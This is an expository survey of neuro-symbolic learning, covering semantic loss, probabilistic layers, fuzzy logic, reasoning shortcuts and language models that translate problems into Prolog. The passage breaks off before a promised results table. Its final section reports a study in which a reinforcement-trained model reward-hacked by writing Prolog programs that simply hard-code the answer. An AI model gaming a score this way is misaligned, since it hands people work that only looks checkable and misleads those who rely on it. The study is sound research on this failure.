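Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, give the example of a car that should move forward if the light is green and the road is clear. As a definition, this would be

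```
forward :- green, clear.
```

Suppose a rule says that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. If the network gives "green" a probability of 0.9 and "clear" 0.8, the program gives "forward" 0.72. But under the closed-world assumption, the rule also means that the car never moves forward in any other situation, which the English sentence doesn't say. If the rule is instead used as a constraint, the network predicts all three statements from the camera image, and the rule excludes only the combination in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car doesn't move.

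Let the network's probability for "forward" be 0.6. If the three predictions are independent, the forbidden combination has a probability of

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288

The seven permitted combinations share the remaining 0.712. There are two main ways to use this number.

### Penalties

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a penalty to the network's error during training. The penalty, called the semantic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. Here it is −ln 0.712 = 0.34. The total error is

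ordinary error + w × semantic loss

and the user chooses w to set how much the rule counts. The penalty pushes "forward" up, but it also pushes "green" and "clear" down, because a red light or a blocked road would satisfy the rule just as well. The rule alone can't reveal which of the three predictions is wrong.

Semantic loss needs no labels, so a network can also learn from unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, only 100 of them labelled, and added the rule that every image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. The rule penalizes the network for splitting its probability between two digits on an unlabelled image, which trains it to favour one. But a standard penalty for spreading probability across digits, which uses no logic, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from training the network to favour a single digit. The case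 for semantic loss is stronger with complicated rules, such as that a set of road segments must form a path, because they have no such simple substitute.

### Guarantees

A penalty affects only training, so the network can still give a forbidden answer once it is in use. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the rule into the network's last layer. This layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

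In the example, "forward" is true only in permitted combinations, so its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.6 / 0.712, or about 0.84. The probability of "green" falls from 0.9 to 0.86 and that of "clear" from 0.8 to 0.72, because both are true in the forbidden combination.

A penalty and a guarantee lead to different answers when the network is badly wrong about one statement. If "forward" had a probability of only 0.3, the forbidden combination would have a probability of 0.504, the highest of the eight. A network trained with a penalty would still give it as the answer. The layer would remove it and answer that the light is green, the road is clear and the car moves.

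Ahmed and colleagues compared both methods on maps from the game *Warcraft II*. The network receives a map of 12 by 12 squares and must mark the route from the top left corner to the bottom right that takes the least effort to travel. A route is valid if it connects the two corners.

| Method | Valid routes | Exactly the cheapest route in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 56.9% | 55.0% |
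| Semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% |

Penalties can work much better on small problems. On grids of 4 by 4 points, semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 75.2%, though the layer again reached 100%.

The guarantee covers only compliance with the rule. If the network fails to detect a child on the road and gives "clear" a high probability, the layer makes "forward" more likely, and the answer still complies with the rule. In a car, a programmer would also want the converse rule, that the car stays put unless the road is clear, but even that doesn't help if the network misclassifies the road as clear.

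### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, instead of using possible worlds, and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) applies this to formulas with variables. A network computes how true "X is a raven" is for a particular photograph, and each formula gets its value from the values of its parts. The value of a statement about all ravens is something like an average of the values for all the photographs. Training adjusts the networks to make the formulas as true as possible.

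*LTNtorch* (2024), a software version of the method, offers three sets of operations. For "A and B", with degrees of truth x and y, they are:

- product: x × y
- Gödel: the smaller of x and y
- Łukasiewicz: x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative

With x = 0.9 and y = 0.8, these give 0.72, 0.8 and 0.7. Their advantage is speed, because the computer evaluates each formula once instead of adding up the probabilities of possible worlds.

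A drawback of fuzzy truth values is that they don't always follow classical logic. Take the statement "the light is green or it is not green", which is always true. If "green" has a value of 0.5, the product version of "or" gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Training to raise this value would push "green" towards 0 or 1, although the statement contains no information about the light. Semantic loss gives the statement a penalty of zero. Xu and colleagues proved that logically equivalent rules always have the same semantic loss, whereas their fuzzy penalties can differ.

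The rule that all ravens are black causes a different problem. One common fuzzy formula for "if A then B" is 1 − x + xy, where x and y are the values of A and B. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) considers a photograph for which "raven" has a value of 0.6 and "black" has 0.5. The formula gives 0.7, and training can increase this by raising "black", lowering "raven", or both. Training may end with "raven" at 0.3 and "black" at 1, which makes the rule fully true. But the only reason to raise "black" was that the bird was probably a raven, and training has lowered the value for "raven" until the bird is classed as probably not one.

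*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) lists three conclusions a person might draw from a photograph that seems to show a white raven: the bird is a black raven, a white bird of another kind, or a real exception to the rule that ravens are black. A person would look at the picture again, but with the formula, the conclusion depends only on arithmetic. Semantic loss has the same fault here, because the probability that the rule holds is also 1 − x + xy when the two predictions are independent.

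Users can choose operations that train better, but they lose some of the logic's properties. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) found that the best combination in experiments took its "and", "or" and "if" from mismatched systems, so many logical equivalences no longer held.

### Why exact answers are expensive

DeepProbLog, semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer all require computing the total probability of the worlds that satisfy some condition, which is called weighted model counting. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case. The number of possible worlds can also grow exponentially. For example, two images of digits have 100 possible readings, and 16 images have 10,000 trillion.

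ProbLog avoids listing the worlds where it can. For the query about Mary, it works in four steps:

1. It keeps only the facts and rules that matter to the query and replaces their variables with names.
2. It rewrites them as one formula: Mary hears the alarm, and there is a burglary or an earthquake.
3. It rearranges the formula so that no two alternatives can be true together. "A burglary or an earthquake" becomes "a burglary, or else no burglary but an earthquake".
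4. It replaces "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition.

The result is called an arithmetic circuit:

0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14

This takes two multiplications and one addition, instead of going through eight worlds. The circuit also yields the gradient, 0.4 for the burglary and 0.45 for the earthquake. Rearranging the formula, called compilation, is the slow step, but a program does it only once for each form of query. New images change the numbers in the circuit but not its shape, so the addition program needs 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. In the 2019 experiments, compilation and the steps before it took about 0.01 seconds for a single-digit sum, and evaluating the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified game of poker, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

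Compilation can't make a hard problem easy, and the circuit is sometimes enormous. Ahmed and colleagues report a circuit size of about 10 billion for routes on the 12 by 12 maps.

A person who understands the problem can sometimes greatly reduce the number of cases to compute. Adding two four-digit numbers involves eight images, one per digit, and 100 million possible readings. Adding column by column requires remembering only whether to carry a one, so each column has 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries. That makes at most 800 cases for all four columns, and the answer is exactly the same. A system called DeepSoftLog uses such a scheme. The drawback is that a correct rule may be far too slow until somebody rewrites it with the computation in mind, a problem Prolog programmers already had with the order of conditions.

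### A common back end

Many systems of this kind now exist, each with its own language and software. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) describes software released in May 2026 that can serve as the engine for many of them. A developer translates a language such as DeepProbLog into DeepLog's simpler one, and DeepLog compiles it into circuits that run on a GPU next to the neural network. To switch from probabilities to fuzzy logic, the developer selects a different set of operations and can leave the rest of the program unchanged. This makes it easier to compare methods fairly.

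The time per query for adding two numbers fell sharply:

| Digits in each number | DeepProbLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 milliseconds | 0.011 milliseconds | 0.0006 milliseconds |
| 2 | 35 milliseconds | 0.041 milliseconds | 0.0015 milliseconds |
| 3 | 132 milliseconds | 2.4 milliseconds | 0.15 milliseconds |
| 4 | no result | 196 milliseconds | 54 milliseconds |

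On a GPU, DeepLog is nearly 900 times as fast as DeepProbLog for three-digit numbers. But adding a fourth digit makes DeepLog about 355 times slower, and if a fifth slowed it by the same factor, a query would take 19 seconds. Better software and hardware have therefore made about one more digit practical. Query time would grow in the same way on special chips for logic.

### Approximate answers

Other systems compute only approximate probabilities. Scallop, which is based on Datalog, keeps only the most probable proofs of an answer, and the user chooses how many. If it kept one proof in the digit example, it would keep the 2 followed by the 3 and drop the 3 followed by the 2, so the probability of the sum 5 would be 0.42 instead of 0.54. Training would also treat the first image as certainly a 2, although the correct probability given the label is 0.78. The error is small when one proof is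 far likelier than the rest, but it can push a network toward the wrong digits early in training, when the network gives all digits about the same probability.

A-NeSI trains a second neural network to estimate the result of the counting. CTSketch stores the program as a large table of inputs and outputs, which it compresses. Both handle much larger problems than exact methods, but neither guarantees that its answers obey the rules.

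### The largest problems so far

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) keeps the guarantee without counting worlds. It settles the network's predictions one at a time, in an order the user chooses. If the network's most probable value is still allowed, CASPER keeps it. Otherwise, it takes the most probable allowed value and adjusts the probabilities just enough to make that value the most probable overall. Compilation beforehand ensures that no early choice leaves a later prediction with no allowed value.

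With the traffic rule and probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, CASPER accepts "green" and "clear" as true, then must make "forward" true as well, so it raises 0.3 to slightly over 0.5. This is fast, but CASPER never compares whole combinations, so the order in which it settles the values can matter a great deal. Suppose "green" and "clear" each had a probability of 0.55 and "forward" had 0.01. In the same order, CASPER would still send the car forward. If it settled "forward" first, it would keep the car still and set "clear" to false. A semantic probabilistic layer would also keep the car still, because that is a much likelier way to satisfy the rule. All these answers obey the rule, but sending the car forward fits the probabilities poorly.

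Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER and its competitors on adding up a row of handwritten digits. The table shows how many seconds each system took for one pass through the training data. A dash means the system exceeded the five-second limit for a single example.

| Method | 2 digits | 16 digits | 64 digits | 256 digits | 1,024 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 58.4 | – | – | – | – |
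| Semantic probabilistic layer | 4.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Scallop (no GPU) | 3,100 | 3,400 | – | – | – |
| DeepSoftLog | 33.3 | 386.6 | – | – | – |
| A-NeSI | 11.8 | 24.7 | 66.4 | 232.3 | 995.8 |
| CTSketch | 0.62 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 60.9 | 239.2 |
| CASPER | 1.5 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 62.3 | 240.3 |

A row of 1,024 digits is a large advance on two, but the task was easier than the original because the training was fully supervised. It therefore did not test whether a network can learn digits from sums alone. The system can also finish in time and still get the sum wrong. A recogniser that reads about 99.5% of digits correctly gets all 1,024 right only about 0.6% of the time. CASPER guarantees that the total matches the digits it reports, even if it has misread some of them.

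The other large test used *Warcraft* maps of 30 by 30 squares. CASPER's routes were always valid, compared with 6.1% of those from the best approximate method, but only 12.1% of CASPER's routes were optimal. On 12 by 12 maps, 78.7% were optimal, about the same as the semantic probabilistic layer achieved in 2022, although that method exceeded the time limit when Konathala and colleagues reran it.

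Nearly all of the benefit came from enforcing the rule at the end. When the researchers trained a network without CASPER and added it afterwards, 78.3% of the routes on the smaller maps were optimal. When they trained with CASPER and then removed it, the network did no better than one trained without it. In the digit experiments with DeepProbLog, by contrast, the rule made learning possible.

The comparison also left out a simpler design, in which the network only estimates how hard each square is to cross and a standard route-finding program then finds the route. The researchers exclude it because it solves a different version of the task. Somebody who just wanted good routes would probably choose it, and it is closer to the addition program, where the network does the recognition and the program does the calculation.

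In one of the tests, a network read the handwritten clues of a Sudoku, a second network filled in the board, a third blanked out the squares that seemed unreliable, and a Prolog program completed the puzzle. With CASPER attached, the second network got 66.0% of boards right, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch. After the Prolog program had finished, the figures were 84.7% and 81.0%, so CASPER's lead shrank from 40.8 percentage points to 3.7.

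### Beyond digits and game maps

Ahmed and colleagues tested their layer on 12 collections of scientific data, including gene functions, medical images and microscopic algae. The rules came from the categories. For example, anything labelled as a species must also be labelled as a member of its genus. For the algae, the layer got every label right in 58.7% of cases, compared with 48.2% for an earlier method that also guaranteed consistent labels. It got every label right in fewer than 7% of cases for most of the gene collections, where the rules kept the labels consistent but couldn't show what a gene does.

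Proposals for business use are at an earlier stage. *Grounding Investor Views* (Florencio, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests using neural predicates to choose investments. Under one rule, a share is promising if it is undervalued, the company's earnings are strong and its finances are healthy. If networks gave these conditions probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the rule would multiply them to give 0.504, and an investment committee could see where that number came from. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the three judgements are independent, which is doubtful if all three networks use the same accounts.

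*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes how people might work with such systems in partly automated driving and in sorting security alerts. Both cases are illustrations rather than deployed systems, and the paper calls neuro-symbolic frameworks for collaboration "still underexplored". Whoever deploys such a system also has to supply the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues note that even software meant to make these methods easier, including DeepLog, leaves that work to the user, so they tested whether language models could do it.

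## Right answers from wrong symbols

Whether a person or a language model writes the rules, they work as intended only if the network uses each symbol for the right thing. In the addition program, the network should give `digit(Image, 2)` a high probability when the image shows a 2. Researchers call this link between a symbol and what it stands for symbol grounding, a term the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced in 1990. In ordinary Prolog the programmer supplies the grounding, because whoever types `parent(susan, mary)` has a particular Susan and Mary in mind. In a neuro-symbolic system, the network usually has to learn it, often from examples labeled only with the final answer.

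A reasoning shortcut is a solution that satisfies the rules and the training labels but gives the symbols the wrong meaning. This can happen even when all the rules and labels are correct.

### Two sums and two readings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use a case small enough to check by hand. A network reads handwritten digits, a program adds them, and the training data contain only two sums, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. Two ways of reading the images fit:

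| Image shows | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

The shortcut turns the two training sums into 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, which are both right. The error is zero, as it would be if the network read the digits correctly, so a network that has learned the shortcut gets no gradient to correct it. More photographs of the same two sums wouldn't help. But the network reads the new pair 1 and 2 as 0 and 1, so the program outputs 1 instead of 3.

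Only two readings of the digits fit the training data. If the network reads a 0 as some digit a, it has to read a 1 as 1 − a and a 2 as 2 − a. No digit is negative, so a is 0 or 1. Adding 1 + 2 = 3 to the training data would rule out the shortcut, because (1 − a) + (2 − a) equals 3 only if a is 0.

### Pedestrians as red lights

The same team's driving example has higher stakes. The rules are that a car stops for a red light and stops for a pedestrian:

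```
stop :- red_light.
stop :- pedestrian.
```

Suppose the network reports a red light whenever it detects a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops every time it should, so tests of its driving don't expose the error.

The confusion becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network with rules that treat the two symbols differently. An ambulance, for example, may pass a red light in an emergency:

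```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light, not emergency.
```

Suppose someone steps into the road during an emergency. The network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the program lets the ambulance drive on, even though both sets of rules are correct.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues worked out how many shortcuts a task allows. Let g be the true combination of symbols in an image, α(g) the combination the network reports, and β the answer that the rules give for a combination. Then

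number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The car's rules cover four combinations of red light and pedestrian, and three of them mean "stop". For each of those three, the network can output any of the three and still be right, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. The fourth combination, with no red light and no pedestrian, has only one option. One of the 27 mappings is correct, so the other 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data include every combination.

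The count depends on the rules, which combinations of symbols occur in training, what the training procedure rewards, and which mappings the network can learn. It is zero if each answer can come from only one combination and all the combinations occur in training. Useful rules seldom meet the first condition, because they are meant to treat different situations alike, as a rule about stopping does.

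A weaker condition is enough when one network reads each image separately. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain it with pairs of identical symbols. Two 0s add up to 0, two 1s to 2, two 2s to 4, and no two of these sums are equal. If all such pairs occur in training, a network that gets every sum right must read every digit correctly. That is why DeepProbLog could learn the digits from sums alone. The condition fails if the digits are only 0 and 1 and the task is to say whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 then always gives the right answer, so no amount of data can reveal the error.

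These results assume that the rules are correct and that each image shows its symbols unambiguously. If both hold and the count is zero, a system like DeepProbLog that fits the labels perfectly has also learned the right meanings. A positive count means only that a shortcut is possible.

Counting the mappings by hand soon becomes impractical. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, present rsbench, a set of test tasks with a tool that counts them before anyone trains a network. For a rule about whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd, the tool found 24 mappings that fit the complete data and 192 that fit a single example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses the simpler question of whether exactly one mapping fits.

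### How often networks learn the wrong symbols

Bortolotti and colleagues scored both the answers and the symbols of several systems. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| System | Digit sums: answers | Digit sums: symbols | Shape patterns: answers | Shape patterns: symbols | Simulated driving: answers | Simulated driving: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
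| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

On a digit-addition task, DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right while misidentifying nearly all the digits. But the training set was designed to make shortcuts possible. It contained only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The result proves that a model can score well on answers while its symbols are useless, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

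Real driving images are better evidence. In the 2023 study, DeepProbLog learned from photographs taken through windscreens, with labels for four actions such as stopping and turning left. It scored 0.714 for the actions and 0.394 for the 21 symbols used to infer them. Shortcuts don't account for the whole gap, because some symbols are hard to recognise. Even when the researchers also supplied labels for the symbols, the symbol score rose to only 0.605.

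### Labels for the symbols

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but somebody has to mark as many as 21 things in every photograph. Labelling also lowered DeepProbLog's score for the actions from 0.714 to 0.682. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every possible combination of symbols.

Labelling only some symbols may not help. When the researchers labelled every 4 and every 9 in the even-and-odd task, DeepProbLog's score for the digits stayed at 0.001. A training term that rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often gave the same score on its own. With both, DeepProbLog reached 0.88, but a network trained with semantic loss reached only 0.415.

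*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes a method that needs only one labelled image per digit. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the labelled image's list serves as a prototype for its digit. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that digit becomes, so every training step uses the labelled images as well as the rules. With this method, DeepProbLog's digit score rose from 0.04 to 0.96. Training an ordinary network beforehand on the labelled images, with over 150 altered copies, raised the score to only 0.55.

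Prototypes helped much less with real driving. With 126 labelled photographs, they raised the symbol score from 0.08 to 0.16. The 2023 study measured 0.394 for plain DeepProbLog on the same collection, so the two experiments evidently differ in set-up or scoring. The method assumes that images of the same thing end up close together, which is much easier with digits than with obstacles on a road. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that earlier versions of the approach need a training objective worked out by hand for each task.

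### Several tasks at once

A network can also learn from two kinds of answer at the same time. If the training data for the two small sums also included the products, 0 × 1 = 0 and 0 × 2 = 0, the shortcut would fail, because it turns the second product into 1 × 1 = 1. Marconato and colleagues tested this on three pairs of digits, with semantic loss:

| Training labels | Answers | Digits |
|---|---|---|
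| Sums only | 0.995 | 0.000 |
| Products only | 1.000 | 0.761 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Adding a second task requires a second set of labels, and the task has to separate the confused symbols. The 2025 overview considers two training pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Labels for the sum and for whether the first digit is larger still allow a network to read the pairs as 3 with 6 and 4 with 1. The overview recommends using the sum and the product instead, and wrongly claims that only the correct reading then fits. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 gets the same sum, 9, and the same product, 20. All three kinds of label are needed to rule out every wrong reading.

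### Limits on what the network can learn

Designers can also build a network that cannot learn certain shortcuts. A network that receives both digits of a sum in one picture can swap them without changing the answer. In the 2023 study, 96.7% of DeepProbLog networks that took in both digits together learned a shortcut, although the training data included every pair. None learned a shortcut when one network read each digit separately.

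This remedy needs no extra labels, but it requires inputs that can be split into separate objects. That is simple with two digits, but in a street scene another program first has to find each object, and it makes mistakes. Reading the objects separately also didn't prevent the failures in the even-and-odd task. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead change the connection between network and logic. They encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and conclude that the design of this connection is critical.

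### Networks that report their doubts

If no practical remedy removes a shortcut, the system can at least flag doubtful symbols. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks to do the same task while disagreeing about the symbols. One network may label pedestrians as red lights, and another may do the reverse. All of them give the right answers, so their average does too, but it has low confidence on pedestrians and red lights and high confidence on green lights. Five to ten networks are enough, according to the overview. The method doesn't correct any symbols, but people can use it to decide which ones to label first.

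A single network of the usual kind can't represent this uncertainty, because systems such as DeepProbLog treat the symbols in an image as independent. Suppose a network is trained on whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ, and is shown a 1 followed by a 0. The labels alone fit "1, 0" and "0, 1" equally well, so each reading should get a probability of 0.5. But a network that gives each digit separately a 0.5 chance of being a 1 assigns 0.25 to each of the four possible readings, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", which contradict the label. Training penalizes this and pushes the network towards putting all the probability on one reading, which may be the wrong one. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that assuming independence prevents a network from representing uncertainty about certain combinations of symbols.

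*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using one network that fills in the symbols in several steps. After the network predicts 1 for the first digit, it can use that prediction to choose 0 for the second.

### What a readable explanation is worth

People often combine logic with a network because a logic program can justify its conclusions, but the justification is trustworthy only if the symbols are grounded. With a shortcut, the car stops for a child and reports that it stopped for a red light. Every rule in that explanation is correct and easy to read, but the fact it starts from is false. Formal checks have the same weakness. An engineer could prove that the program always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but that doesn't help if the network never sets it to true.

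Defenders of these systems can reply that an ordinary network has the same fault, but it's harder to see. The rsbench scores support them, since the networks without rules did no better on the symbols. But those networks have no named symbols, so the researchers had to estimate them from internal activity, using a method that adds noise. When the researchers tested the systems on simulated driving with the ambulance's rules, DeepProbLog's score for actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and the ordinary network's from 0.93 to 0.47. The network using CLIP had the lowest symbol score of all, yet its action score fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, so symbol scores don't reliably predict how well a system copes with new rules.

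The reply is right that named symbols are easier to check. Anyone with a few hundred labelled photographs can compare the network's `pedestrian` output with the labels, but the name can make this check seem unnecessary.

Developers may also be able to start with a model that has already learned from captioned images what a pedestrian looks like. The overview describes this as promising but cites studies in which such models misidentified basic visual concepts. When Bortolotti and colleagues tested in 2026 whether language models can write the rules, they excluded grounding by giving each model a complete list of the symbols and their meanings.

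## Language models that write the rules

Bortolotti and colleagues gave each model the symbols so that they could test only the step of turning an English description into a formula. That step is one of the four kinds of work that made hand-written rules expensive. The other three are finding out what the specialists know, making the rules work together, and keeping them correct as the world changes. A language model can write a rule in seconds, but this saves little time if many of the rules are wrong or if checking a rule takes as long as writing one used to.

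Auto-formalization is the machine translation of ordinary language into formal logic or code. The term comes from mathematics, but researchers now use it for any task in which a language model writes the formal version and a solver works out the answer.

### From a word problem to a program

Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell altogether? The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that researchers often use to test language models. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, give a Prolog program for it, roughly like this one:

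```
:- use_module(library(clpq)).

clips(natalia, april, 48).

solve(Total) :-
    clips(natalia, april, April),
    { May = April / 2 },
    { Total = April + May }.
```

The first line loads a library for arithmetic, and the braces mark the equations that the library solves. The query `solve(Total)` returns 72.

A language model can write such a program itself. Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *PrologMCP*, describe software that connects a model to Prolog in a loop:

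1. The model reads the problem and writes a program and a query.
2. Prolog loads the program and runs the query.
3. If the program doesn't load or run, the software sends the model the error message and, where possible, the line that caused it.
4. The model revises the program and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

If the model misspells `clips` as `clip` inside the rule, Prolog reports that no such predicate exists, and the model can easily fix it. But if the model writes `April * 2` instead of `April / 2`, the program runs without an error and returns 144. Mensfelt and colleagues point out that no procedure can directly check whether a program means the same as the original text. Researchers use a substitute, such as comparing the program's answer with a known one, but most problems outside of tests don't come with a known answer.

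### Whether strong models still need a solver

Early results were encouraging. In *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024) asked language models to write Prolog programs and let them retry until a program ran. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 got 80.4% of the answers right with Prolog and 57.1% when it reasoned in prose. GPT-4 got 95.2% with Prolog and 92.0% in prose. The comparison favoured Prolog a little, because the prose scores came from other publications and didn't include retries.

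One of their puzzles asks for a four-digit number whose digits get smaller from left to right and add up to 20. The last digit is odd, the two middle digits differ by more than 3, and one digit is four times another. When GPT-4 answered in prose, it gave 9731, wrongly claiming that 3 is four times 1. When it wrote a Prolog program instead, it only had to state the conditions, and Prolog found the right answer, 9821.

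Newer models reason at length before they answer and rarely make mistakes like that. Mensfelt and colleagues tested both methods on 400 questions about invented people and animals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all of them right, whether it reasoned at length or wrote Prolog. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini got 99.8% right without Prolog. The older GPT-4.1 got 76.2% right when it answered in one word and 100% with Prolog, so the solver made a large difference only for the weaker model.

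They then chose 200 harder questions in which "not" has an unusual meaning. "Charlie is not dull" counts as true if "Charlie is dull" isn't among the starting facts, even if the rules later imply it. The reasoning models had this definition in their instructions but sometimes used the usual meaning anyway, and their scores dropped to 95% and 94%. With Prolog, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 99%. However, the instructions for writing Prolog explained exactly how to encode the unusual "not", so people had already done the hardest part of the translation.

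A solver has a clearer advantage when the derivation is long. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight reasoning models ready-made Prolog programs and asked whether a query followed, without letting the models run Prolog. The programs had no recursion and only one rule per predicate, so the models never had to choose between rules. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing once the longest chain of rules had more than ten steps. The best, GPT-5.5, got 67% right at 20 steps. SWI-Prolog, a widely used Prolog system, took half a second on the largest programs.

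Many of the models increasingly answered that the query couldn't be proved, whether or not it could. Their reasons were often wrong even when their answers were correct. At 22 steps, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 queries, but the summaries of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. The researchers limited how much each model could write, and a higher limit might have helped.

The advantage can disappear when the model has to write the program too. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three kinds of scheduling problem and a logic puzzle. Models did better by answering directly than by writing a program in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task, according to the paper's summary, or 16 according to its detailed results. Most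 of the semantic errors in the programs were wrongly stated constraints, such as a wrong time for a meeting. A program with the wrong time still runs, so the model gets no error message prompting it to revise the program.

The choice of programming language also matters. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 kinds of problem, such as scheduling bus drivers and locating warehouses. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 63.4% of the cases in plain Python and 70.2% when its Python program called a solver. It solved only 52.2% when it wrote for the same solver in MiniZinc, a specialised declarative language. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' greater familiarity with Python. They didn't test Prolog, but it also has few users, which may now put it at a disadvantage with language models as well as with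 employers.

Real regulations give the most mixed results. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, asked models to apply American tax, housing and immigration rules and airlines' baggage policies. The models either answered directly or translated the rules and the facts of the case into Prolog. These are GPT-5.1's scores on the hardest cases:

| Task | Direct answer | Prolog, no sample programs | Prolog, with sample programs |
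|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of income tax | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Airline baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Housing law, yes or no | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| Tax law, yes or no | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the others give F1 scores multiplied by 100. Each row covers only 28 to 80 cases, so the margins of error are as large as 19 points either way. Prolog helped GPT-5.1 calculate sums of money but seems to have hurt it on yes-or-no questions about tax. That pattern didn't hold for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got 41.2% of the tax amounts right when it answered directly and 21.9% with Prolog. Many of the wrong answers came from Prolog programs that ran normally.

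A solver therefore seems to help most when the rules are easy to translate and the derivation is long. Statutes tend to be hard to translate, and applying them to one case may take only a few steps.

### Programs that only print the answer

A model can give a correct answer without writing any rules. Mellgren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with three billion weights, to use Prolog by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several programs for each problem, and training made the ones with higher scores more likely. In the basic scoring scheme, a program earned 2 points for the right number, 1 for a wrong number and 0.5 for running without producing a number. It also earned smaller bonuses for Prolog syntax and for following the required layout.

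The most accurate version got 89.87% of 375 problems right. But only 1.60% of its programs, or six of them, passed a check for logical structure. In one problem, Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. Today she bakes half of the rest, and tomorrow she bakes a third of what is still missing. The model worked out in prose that she would then need 10 more, and wrote this rule:

```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
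```

This program contains no reasoning for Prolog to carry out or for a reader to check. If Louise needed 120 cakes, a person could change one number in a proper program and get the new answer, 20, but this one would still return 10.

Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the training. They conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and programs that people can check. To test this, they also tried a scoring scheme with extra points for facts and equations and a penalty for answers typed straight into the program. They combined both schemes with different instructions to the model. These are the results when it had up to 20 attempts per problem:

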